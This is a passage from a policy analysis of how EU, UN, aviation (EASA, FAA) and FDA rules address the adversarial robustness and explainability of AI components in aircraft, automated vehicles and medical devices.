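Critics can reply that manufacturers didn't need to wait for the harmonised standards, which are voluntary. Manufacturers can already run published attacks, hire outsiders to design new ones and record the results. Companies that sell AI systems also commonly help write the standards, so postponing a law whenever standards are late gives them little reason to finish them quickly. The new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards, but if the work falls behind again, anyone who wants another postponement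 can make the same argument in 2027.

The exemption for existing products is harder to defend than the delay. The high-risk requirements don't apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly after that date. The recitals extend this to every later unit of the same type and model. If a company sells its first AI-controlled infusion pump in July 2028, it can keep selling identical pumps for years without meeting Article 15, though medical-device law still applies. Each month of delay allows more products to qualify for the exemption.

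This is the wrong incentive for adversarial robustness. A company that redesigns a model to remove a weakness may have to meet the full requirements, but leaving the model unchanged gives attackers more time to study it. Legislators could have exempted such security fixes or set a date by which every product still on sale had to comply. They set a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, but none for systems sold only to private buyers.

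## How does aviation certify learned components?

The AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft to aviation law, and aviation regulators have worked out at unusual length what the maker of a learned component must show. The main text is EASA's March 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, which sets out dozens of objectives and, for many of them, the kinds of evidence the agency expects to accept. The paper isn't law, but EASA can apply its objectives to individual projects until formal rules exist.

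Issue 02 covers two levels of automation. At Level 1, the system informs or advises a person, who makes every decision and takes every action. At Level 2, the system can also act by itself, but a person supervises it and can override it at any time.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Conventional certification depends on tracing requirements to code, which nobody can do for a neural network's weights. EASA instead uses learning assurance, a planned set of steps for finding and correcting errors in the learning process. These steps must give the maker confidence that the component meets its requirements, works on inputs it hasn't seen and copes with adverse conditions.

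Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from the system's requirements to the code, then up the other from tests of single parts to tests of the whole. For machine learning, EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. A company building a camera system to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line would go through roughly these steps:

1. Write the requirements for the camera component and declare the conditions in which it has to work.
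2. Collect and label images, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose a type of model, set acceptable levels for its performance, and train it.
4. Test the trained model on the images kept apart for that purpose.
5. Convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft's computer, and check that its behaviour hasn't changed.
6. Test that version alone, then with the real sensors, and finally in the complete system.

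The first V ends with step 4. If the model performs poorly in that step, the engineers go back to the data or the training settings. They may need new test images, because a test set that has guided their changes no longer shows how the model performs on unfamiliar images.

### A declared domain in place of traceability

The company describes the operational design domain as a set of parameters with permitted ranges. Some parameters concern the surroundings, such as rain and time of day, and others concern the camera, such as contrast and vibration blur. The images must cover this domain. The company must also be able to trace each image to its source and reproduce every change it made to the data.

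The declared domain partly makes up for the missing link between requirements and code. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of the concept paper's next version, reports that EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. If the aircraft leaves the centre line, an investigator can at least check whether the conditions were inside the domain and whether the test images covered them.

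Defining a system's operating domain by ranges of declared parameters works better for weather than for attackers. An attacker could paint a misleading pattern on the taxiway and wait for a dry, bright day, when every parameter is within its range. The system would be inside its domain, but good coverage of dry, bright days would be no evidence that it could handle the pattern.

Even without an attacker, coverage is hard to establish. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and count the images in each. Ten parameters with five ranges each would give almost ten million boxes. For the final check of the model's performance, EASA expects coverage of all pairs of parameters, which in this example could mean as few as 1,125 combinations. A failure that needs three conditions at once, such as wet tarmac, low sun and worn paint,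 might then go unnoticed.

EASA's research project MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) looked for concrete ways to meet the learning assurance objectives. EASA reports from the project that engineers have to assess a dataset's completeness case by case, with several methods, and that this usually takes extensive expert work and judgement. One method compresses the data into a two- or three-dimensional plot, where an empty area may reveal missing conditions. Another compares samples across datasets to see whether the test images resemble the training images. These methods help experts find gaps, but they don't give regulators a simple pass-or-fail test.

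### Predicting performance on new images

Objective LM-04 is a single sentence: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Such a bound limits the gap between the error rate during development and the error rate in service. One classic bound, which EASA cites, holds with probability 1 − δ:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

*G* is the gap, *N* is the number of training examples, and *d* measures how flexible the type of model is. A more flexible model can fit the training images more closely without learning anything that applies to new images.

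For large networks, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. If *d* is one million and the company has one million training images, then at 95% confidence the error rate in service could be 83 percentage points higher than in training. With a hundred million images, the gap could still be 23 points. EASA acknowledges that this approach often requires an unreasonable amount of data for neural networks, and also accepts the idea of deriving a bound from the test set.

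That works much better. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,500 independent test images are enough to put the measured error rate within one percentage point of the true rate with 95% confidence, however flexible the model is. But successive frames from one video aren't independent, so the company would need many separate taxi runs. One percentage point is also a wide margin for a safety-critical component. And like a count of failure-free hours, the bound doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the inputs.

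### Stability and attacks

Stability concerns how a model handles the small disturbances of normal operation, such as sensor noise. Under objective LM-12, the maker has to "perform and document the verification of the stability of the trained model" across its whole operational design domain. EASA expects test cases with such disturbances in ordinary conditions and at the edges of the domain. There is no common pass mark, so the maker has to propose and justify an acceptable level of stability.

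Issue 02 deals with adversarial inputs in two places. The first is LM-13, on "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions". The test cases should include snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and "adversarial" cases, which EASA describes as cases that aren't based on the requirements but may affect the component's expected behaviour. That description doesn't mention an attacker, and a manufacturer could try to satisfy it with a few unusual photographs.

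EASA suggests a more demanding method, in which an optimisation program searches for harmful inputs as an adversary would. The maker could then add those inputs to the training data. But objective LM-13 doesn't specify a threat model or what rate of successful attacks is unacceptable, so two makers could both report meeting it after tests of very different strength.

The version of the model that flies gets less attention. EASA's suggested robustness tests for it include bad weather and inputs from outside the domain, but no adversarial cases. The maker has to show that converting the model for flight preserved its properties, but this covers resistance to attack only if the maker listed it as one of them. Resistance is worth checking after the conversion, because rounding differences between computers can decide whether an attack works.

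The second place is a group of security objectives, IS-01 to IS-03, which require the maker to identify the security risks that machine learning introduces, document how it will address them and verify that its protections work. EASA recommends considering evasion attacks, data poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which someone studies a model by sending it carefully chosen inputs. The separate mention of evasion helps because the existing security rules for aircraft concern unauthorised electronic interaction, which doesn't obviously include a pattern painted on a taxiway.

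EASA acknowledges that no recognised protection works in every case and that a learned component's protection may weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely when they meet a new kind of attack. These are also good reasons to repeat attack tests, but Issue 02 sets no interval for them. Makers must define measurements, thresholds and evaluation periods for monitoring a system in service. This monitoring could show that a camera is getting worse in fog, but not how it would respond to an attack that nobody has yet tried on a real aircraft.

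### The explainability objectives

To meet the objectives for development explainability, the maker first lists the people other than end users who need explanations, such as its engineers, the certification authority and accident investigators, and states what each group needs. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help find remaining bias and support the claim that the component has no unintended behaviour. For the taxiing camera, engineers might want to know whether it follows the centre line or the lights along the taxiway.

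EXP-03 then requires the maker to "identify and document the methods at AI/ML item and/or output level" that meet those needs. Item-level explanations, such as pictures that most strongly activate parts of the network, concern the model as a whole. Output-level explanations concern a single result, and the methods EASA expects to accept include heat maps and simplified local models similar to LIME. EASA describes these methods as illustrative and expects them to change with research.

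Like the AI Act, EXP-03 doesn't require a fidelity test. An authority would still have grounds to reject a heat map that fails the randomisation check, because EASA's definition of explainability requires information to be reliable as well as understandable.

EXP-04 requires the system to show a confidence level for its output. A pilot can use this more quickly than a heat map, but a network can report high confidence in a wrong output, especially when an attacker has chosen the input. Issue 02 also rules out systems that could make people rely on them too much, and calls for tests to verify that users can still supervise them. These provisions may protect pilots better than any particular explanation method, because explanations often make people accept wrong outputs as well as correct ones.

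### What EASA doesn't yet accept

EASA intends its exclusion of assurance levels A and B to be temporary. It cites limited operational experience and a current lack of acceptable evidence for some of the hardest objectives at those levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels, it initially accepts only Level D.

Issue 02 also bars components that continue to learn in operation. The maker has to freeze the model before approval and confirm that the system can't learn online. This prevents an attacker from gradually corrupting the model in flight, and it means that the model in service is the one that was tested. It also makes repairs slower. If researchers discover an attack on the taxiing camera, the maker can't deploy a retrained model without new evidence of its stability and robustness. EASA can already order corrections to unsafe aircraft, but only after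 someone recognises the weakness as an unsafe condition.

### From guidance to rules

EASA (2026) and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the page of a working group at a European body for aviation standards, give these dates for the main documents:

| Document | Scope | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024 |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed 10 November 2025 |
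| Concept paper, Issue 03 | More techniques and higher automation | Proposed 3 June 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for machine learning | Draft, publication due 31 December 2026 |

EASA presents Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's aviation training article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that makers would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. The proposal keeps the ban on learning during operation and initially limits how critical a learned component may be.

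A second proposal is supposed to connect these general specifications to existing aviation rules. EASA's plan for the work lists regulations on air traffic management, aerodromes, pilot licensing and information security, among others. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026, but it wasn't among the recent deliverables EASA listed that September.

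Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also adds Level 3, where the person responsible may supervise from a distance or not be present at all. Comments were due by 12 August 2026.

The joint industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 by the US-based engineering standards body SAE International, has a narrower scope. Its first edition covers only models trained on labelled data and frozen before use, up to Level C for aircraft, according to a committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). For air traffic software, the draft goes one level higher than Issue 02, so its users can't assume EASA will accept everything it covers. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but had about 1,800 comments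 from a first ballot to deal with, and the date has since moved to the end of the year.

The first edition of the standard leaves out information security. EUROCAE is drafting a separate report on security concerns, due on the same date. Makers will therefore probably need a source other than the standard for the threat models missing from Issue 02.

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual projects instead of general guidance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the two agencies. The FAA's 2024 roadmap contains principles but no detailed certification rules. Under the roadmap, makers should use existing procedures unless these are clearly inadequate, and should begin with low-risk functions. The first approvals are for models that don't change after deployment. Certification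 will require evidence that people can either understand or oversee the AI's decisions. These are different standards, because a pilot can oversee a system without understanding how it works.

Collins Aerospace has gone through much of this process with a small neural network it built to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The function has assurance Level D, and the pilot always decides whether to follow the advice.

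This is a useful precedent but an easy case. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation, so engineers should be able to calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's. No such algorithm exists for recognising a painted line in the rain. An attacker would also gain little by corrupting a recommendation that the pilot can ignore.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed properties it expects makers to set requirements for and measure, including the model's expected error, the completeness of its data, its behaviour inside and outside its domain, and its sensitivity to input changes. The list does not specify whether makers should measure sensitivity with random noise or by searching for the worst possible change.

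The FAA worries that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how a model was developed and too little on how the finished model performs. The criticism is fair for adversarial testing, which has to check whether attacks work on the finished model, however carefully the maker chose the training images. Development records are still useful when testers find a fault, because they may reveal poisoned data or a missing category of images.

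Bezzecchi and colleagues want the two agencies to accept each other's findings. In the meantime, they advise manufacturers to prepare for whichever agency's requirement is stricter on each point. They work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, which would have to pay for any duplicated certification. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE presented the draft standard at the FAA's continuing technical meetings with industry.

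### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants a stricter condition. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, and that calling a system AI doesn't justify less control or understanding. ECA also opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in such uses, which conflicts with both Level 2 and Level 3 of EASA's classification. It wants periodic reassessments that consider technological advances as well as changes to the system, which is closer to regular testing than anything in Issue 02.

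EASA holds that an explanation should suit its audience and the risk. In September 2026, it told aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". In Issue 02, EASA also accepts that makers can't always explain a model's inner workings, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

The two sides disagree about whether evidence of how a component behaves can replace an understanding of how it works. Taken literally, ECA's condition would exclude all neural networks that process camera images, since no current method lets a person follow their processing from pixels to output. That seems too strict for a tool whose advice a pilot can easily check. It is much more reasonable for a component that controls the aircraft, where a wrong output can cause an accident before anyone reacts. For now, EASA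 achieves a similar result by excluding learned components from the most critical functions.

Issue 03 could widen the disagreement. According to mefby, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its possible failures would otherwise require. The reduction wouldn't apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. Issue 02 had ruled out such reductions within learned components, and ECA wants AI to meet the same standards as any other critical equipment. The argument for the change is that strict requirements can keep a life-saving system out of the cockpit. But makers would probably estimate the benefit from ordinary flights, and would then need less evidence about how the system performs when someone is trying to fool it.

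## How are self-driving vehicles approved?

The AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, so the requirements for a car's sign-reading camera must come from vehicle law. Much of that law originates in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body known as WP.29. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two instruments on automated driving systems, which do all the steering, braking and accelerating while switched on. The two instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, contain much the same technical requirements but have different legal effects.

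Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. An authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, and the other members that apply the regulation accept its approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. This regulation has no legal force in a country until the government writes it into national rules, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026).

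Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet either. The United Nations' (2026) treaty notice of 30 July gives the members six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, however, said the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

### What a maker has to show

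The rules cover systems that need a person ready to take over when asked (Level 3) and systems that need no human supervision (Levels 4 and 5). Both kinds must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver".

*ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle regulations, summarises proposed guidance on this standard. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard, and no approach would count as better than the others. One company could compare its crash rate with human drivers' rate, while another could simulate how a careful driver would have reacted in each situation.

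The maker first needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures that covers the vehicle from design to retirement. An auditor checks these procedures. The maker then tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must also show that the tests are credible, for example by checking that the simulated car brakes like the real one. All this evidence goes into a safety case.

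After a vehicle is sold, its maker must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. According to Sandhu and colleagues, reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the operational design domain. The maker must also be able to disable the system remotely. If a working attack began to circulate, the company could switch off the feature across the fleet while it looked for a fix.

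The rules rely more on these duties than on strict tests with pass marks, as the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). This is sensible because if the law prescribed a hundred stop signs that every car had to recognise, makers would train their cars on those hundred signs.

The disadvantage is that the result depends heavily on how well the authority can judge a safety case. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Because members recognise each other's approvals, a car that one authority examined leniently can go on sale in many countries.

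### Is there a duty to explain the AI or attack it?

Published outlines of the two instruments list neither explainability nor adversarial robustness testing as a requirement. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes six groups of provisions in the draft: driving, users, company procedures, tests, the safety case and monitoring. Sandhu and colleagues add logging, cybersecurity controls and an assumption that the software won't keep learning in the vehicle. A maker could still include heat maps or adversarial tests in its safety case, and an authority could ask for them.

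In October 2026, Japan presented a paper to the drafting group on end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Japan worries that people can't see how such a model reaches its decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may not find the root cause of an accident. It proposes to identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements and then consider amendments. This is further evidence that the new rules don't require an explanation, since Japan would otherwise have little need to start by identifying the issues.

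End-to-end systems are on the agenda for the group's next phase, which begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until any amendment passes, authorities will have to rely on a guidance document that went to the forum in November. An earlier draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), explains the requirements without adding obligations. Such guidance could advise authorities to expect attack tests as evidence, but it couldn't create a new duty to run them.

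### What the recorder keeps

Every vehicle under the new rules needs a data storage system for automated driving, which records safety-relevant data. Investigators of the Tempe crash relied on such a log, but a log from an end-to-end model would be less informative.

Conventional event data recorders keep a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed and braking. A new UN group, which first met on 30 November 2026, is to draft a version for automated vehicles. Its proposed mandate, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), also includes making the data survive fires, improving what triggers a recording and adding data elements. To help investigate a suspected attack, the added elements would have to include camera images and the version of the AI model, because speed and braking data can't reveal a sticker on a stop sign.

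### Does the cybersecurity regulation cover a doctored sign?

UN Regulation No. 155, from 2021, is the main UN rule on attacks against vehicles. It requires the maker to have a cybersecurity management system, which is a set of company procedures that an authority assesses. The maker must identify threats, reduce the risks, test whether its protections work and keep its risk assessment up to date. The certificate for the management system lasts at most three years, and the maker must report its monitoring results to the authority at least once a year. These recurring duties are the closest equivalent in vehicle law to regular attack testing.

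But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a road sign doesn't touch any component of the car. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. However, the sensor entry comes under physical manipulation of the vehicle's own systems, and its example is someone holding a magnet to a sensor on the gearbox.

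An authority could still argue that Regulation No. 155 covers adversarial inputs, because makers must also consider relevant threats that aren't on the list. Laser pulses fired into a lidar are probably the easiest case, since they act directly on an electronic part, while a printed sign is harder to fit under the regulation. The wording is unclear enough that a maker could thoroughly test its passwords, radio links and updates, never test its camera against a doctored sign, and still claim to comply.

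The same gap could affect reporting. A proposal for the guidance document, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would describe one kind of reportable incident as any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit (one of the car's small computers). It would delete a separate entry on manipulation of the system's control channel. If a car then ran a doctored stop sign without hitting anything, there might be no cybersecurity report, because all the car's computers had worked as built.

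In September 2026 the forum's working party on automated vehicles approved a supplement that clarifies the scope of Regulation No. 155. Nothing in the session summary suggests that the supplement extends the regulation to sensor deception.

### When does a retrained model need new approval?

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. It defines software to include digital data as well as instructions, so a change to a neural network's weights alone should count as an update. The manufacturer must have a process for deciding whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. An identification number lets an inspector check which approved software is in the car.

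This approach works well when a programmer changes a braking rule, because everyone can see which function changed. Retraining a network, however, may alter every weight without changing the description of what it does. A retrained sign reader could score slightly better on average but have a new weakness to one printed pattern. The maker is the first to judge whether such a change matters, and ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the weakness.

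The forum's earlier statements support a fairly strict reading. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises the forum's recommendation that AI updates shouldn't significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to the approval needs approval itself.

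In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities regulate AI through an "AI management system" instead of through technical requirements. Makers would run this system, which would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. The approach would avoid both AI-specific test procedures and the re-approval of model updates.

The proposal would improve security in one way, by letting a company repair a known weakness without waiting for an authority. But it would also let the company release a model with new weaknesses that no outsider had examined. The overall effect on security would depend largely on whether the management system required attack tests before each release.

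### The working group on AI

In early 2025, the UK and Germany proposed a UN working group on AI in vehicles. Manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but approval authorities and their technical services had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers had developed the AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). General AI laws might not suit vehicles either. The forum set up the group that March.

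The group's job is to write a non-binding reference document on uses, risks and good practice. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that by April 2026 it had a draft catalogue of 23 risks, including black-box behaviour, data poisoning and insufficient test coverage. For each risk, the catalogue listed standards and frameworks that might help manage it. OICA and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, offered a version with 14 risks. Some risks overlap, so a shorter list isn't necessarily weaker.

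The comments that followed in June, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), show the disagreements more clearly. France supported keeping "adversarial input manipulation" in the list, which suggests that someone had wanted to remove it. It also wanted to keep the risk that a model's estimate of its own uncertainty is wrong. OICA and CLEPA wanted to cut the table of risk-management practices down to the titles and references of standards, and questioned the need for longer descriptions of the risks. AAPC, an American carmakers' group, asked for neutral, factual language that wouldn't pre-empt future regulation.

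Germany and Japan instead proposed recommended requirements, including requirements for datasets, defined test criteria and thresholds, and evaluation throughout a vehicle's lifetime. These would give an authority something to check, while a reference to a standard alone would give it little more to check than it had when the group began.

The group didn't finish in time for the forum's June session, and the forum extended the group's mandate by a year, to June 2027. The chairs have since begun restructuring the draft because of what GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises as "structural shortcomings". The group met in Tokyo in October, scheduled an online meeting for November and plans to meet in Washington in January. Sweden has already said that the forum will eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI, which can't be done with a list of risks.

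### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks

ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, is the standard the draft catalogue cites most directly for AI safety in cars. It extends the vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a kind of preliminary standard, and manufacturers can choose whether to follow it.

A company that applied it to the sign camera would translate the car's safety requirements into requirements for the network, such as a maximum rate of missed stop signs at a certain distance. It would specify what the training and test images must contain and check them for gaps. It would then analyse how the network's errors could endanger people, test the network and the complete system, and assemble the evidence into an assurance argument. Monitoring continues once the car is on the road.

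This closely resembles the University of York's AMLAS method and gives auditors much of the frame of reference they lacked. It doesn't set a common pass mark, because each maker derives the thresholds from its own vehicle and the vehicle's intended use. Deliberate attacks are mainly the subject of another standard, ISO/SAE 21434 on cybersecurity engineering, so both standards could fail to cover a doctored sign.

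### National rules

| | Who decides before sale | Rule specific to automated driving | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Approval authority | EU rules of 2022; Regulation No. 185 to follow | EU rules in force |
| United States | Maker | No binding federal safety standard | Voluntary guidance under revision |
| Great Britain | Government | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not yet fully in force |
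| China | Government | GB 44721:2026 | Applies to new types from July 2027 |

The European Commission's (2022) rules for fully automated vehicles also require approval before sale. When the Commission adds the AI Act's requirements to further vehicle rules, it must decide which parts of a car those requirements cover. Fernández Llorca et al. (2025) note that laws on machinery and lifts describe safety components as parts the product can work without, such as an emergency stop. In a self-driving car, almost every part that matters for safety is also necessary for driving, so an EU rule that used this narrower definition could exclude the main perception network.

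In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which covers how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can order a recall afterwards if it finds a safety defect. The agency asked for comments on the draft global regulation in January 2026. AAMVA (2026), an association of state and provincial motor vehicle administrators, supported the agency's preference for performance-based requirements.

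Other recent federal steps mostly remove obstacles or collect information. In March, NHTSA (2026) proposed to drop the requirement for a gear-position display in vehicles without manual controls. It is also seeking to reinstate, with changes, its incident reporting scheme for automated driving and advanced driver assistance (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

In July NHTSA opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance. Its 15 suggested topics include safety cases, advanced test methods and data monitoring, but none is specifically about cybersecurity, adversarial attack or explaining AI. An American maker could cover attacks under several of those topics or leave them out entirely.

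Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. The government authorises a vehicle for self-driving, and a company takes legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, and could learn about attacks this way if they can get the recordings and the model. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

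China has gone furthest towards fixed national rules. GB 44721:2026 covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs says it will apply to all types from July 2028. For example, if a Level 3 user fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside, or within its lane if a severe failure makes that unsafe. China told the UN working party in January that its national regulation built on the global draft with more detailed provisions.

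Detailed rules may still not cover adversarial examples, because a prescribed test covers only the attacks its drafters had in mind. China's separate mandatory standard on vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024, includes test methods, but these concern external connections, communications, updates and data.

### Can approval by results deal with an attacker?

Supporters of approving vehicles by results can point out that the public cares about injuries, whatever kind of software causes or prevents them. A rule for neural networks may be out of date before it takes effect. A fixed attack test on a camera could also mislead, since most published attacks on road signs failed on commercial cars. A careful safety case for the whole car would account for the map, the stored signs and the other sensors.

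An average crash rate can hide a weakness that an attacker can exploit at will. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have one injury crash per million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 automated cars, each driving 50,000 kilometres a year, would have 500 such crashes a year, but it has only 100. If someone then puts up doctored signs at several junctions and causes 50 more, the total of 150 still makes the fleet look more than three times as safe as human drivers.

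For that year, a supporter could rightly say that the self-driving vehicle was safer and that banning it would have caused more injuries than the attacker did. But the attacker chose the number 50, so it is weak evidence about the following year, when others may copy the pattern. Regulators need evidence of how easily the attack works and how quickly the maker can stop it to decide on approval.

Monitoring can also miss attacks on a car's sensors. The European Commission has presented research on indicators that could warn of danger before a crash, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. One indicator, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This indicator is useful for spotting ordinary faults, but if an automated car calculates the distance from its own lidar and a laser has hidden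 the vehicle ahead, the indicator will show an empty road.

The human benchmark is a better way to bring attacks into the assessment. A careful driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and sees a pedestrian whom a laser has removed from the lidar data. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the duty as preventing reasonably foreseeable and preventable deaths and injuries. Attacks that researchers have published and demonstrated on real roads are hard to call unforeseeable. An authority could therefore ask a maker to compare its car with a careful driver in those situations, without creating a separate standard for AI.

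This seems a sound reading of the new rules, and it keeps their main advantage, which is that the maker may pass with a robust network, a map or a second sensor. But it depends on the authority thinking to ask and having staff who can tell a strong attack from a weak one. The authority may also need access to a supplier's model, and the UK has warned that approving driving systems separately from the vehicle could lead suppliers to withhold information. Under the 1958 agreement, a maker that dislikes one authority's questions can apply to another.

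## What is asked of medical devices, machinery and critical infrastructure?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a medical device in the United States, has listed the attacks on AI models that it wants device makers to consider, whereas carmakers may be asked about doctored road signs only if an approval authority thinks to raise them. But the FDA's list is only advice, and the law behind it concerns software in general. The rules for factory robots, power grids and railways also combine specific advice with general law.

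### Attacks on medical devices

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what a maker should submit when applying to sell a device that uses AI. It names data poisoning and "model evasion" (attacks with adversarial examples) as threats. It suggests adversarial training and strict checks on inputs to counter evasion. The FDA also asks makers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy from this training.

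The draft recommends at least two kinds of security test. In fuzz testing, a program sends the device malformed inputs, such as damaged image files, to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. In penetration testing, experts try to break into the device. Neither test has to include a search for adversarial examples. An adversarial X-ray can be a valid image file, so a device that handles every damaged file correctly may still misread it.

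A reviewer could still object if a maker lists evasion as a risk but submits only fuzz tests, because the draft asks makers to explain why their tests suit the risks of their model.

These recommendations are not binding. The document is a draft from January 2025, and even the final version would let manufacturers meet the legal requirements in other ways. FDA had earlier put the final version on its lower-priority list, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

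A 2022 statute, the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, sets the binding security duties. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, list the software components, and have procedures that give "reasonable assurance" of security. The maker must also patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle and critical ones as soon as possible.

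The statute's regular cycle applies to repairs but not to tests. The statute also doesn't define "vulnerability", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model's weakness to one pattern of pixels. If it does, patching the weakness may require retraining the model. An X-ray reader that can't connect to the internet falls outside the statute, although someone on the hospital's internal network could still alter its images.

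The statute does let the US health secretary issue regulations that add requirements for demonstrating reasonable assurance of security. The government could probably use this power to require adversarial testing of connected devices without new legislation.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) is final but non-binding guidance on how makers can meet the statute. For penetration tests, FDA recommends reporting the testers' expertise, their independence from the developers, their methods and how long they spent. A reviewer would need the same information to judge an adversarial test of an AI model. FDA also recognises that a flaw too rare to matter in ordinary use may still need fixing if someone can exploit it.

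### Testing a device on difficult inputs

Separately from security, the AI draft recommends testing whether a model works reliably despite foreseeable changes in its inputs. For a phone app that examines skin lesions, these changes might be a rotated picture, different lighting or random noise. Such tests measure ordinary robustness, not adversarial robustness.

FDA also warns about filters that discard poor images before they reach the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that two apps check the same 1,000 pictures for skin disease. App A rejects 200 and gets 760 of the remaining 800 right, or 95%. App B rejects only 20 and gets 882 of the remaining 980 right, or 90%. App A may score higher only because it rejected the hard cases. Counting every rejection as an error, which FDA suggests as a worst-case check, gives 76% for A and 88% for B.

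The same check would be useful in adversarial tests. FDA suggests strict input checks as one defence against evasion, but a filter that rejects most images will stop most attacks and also prevent most diagnoses.

### What FDA asks about explanations

The FDA recommends that a device's labelling state what the model's output means, what data the developers used, how well the device performs for different groups of patients, and its known limitations. It doesn't ask for every device to explain individual outputs.

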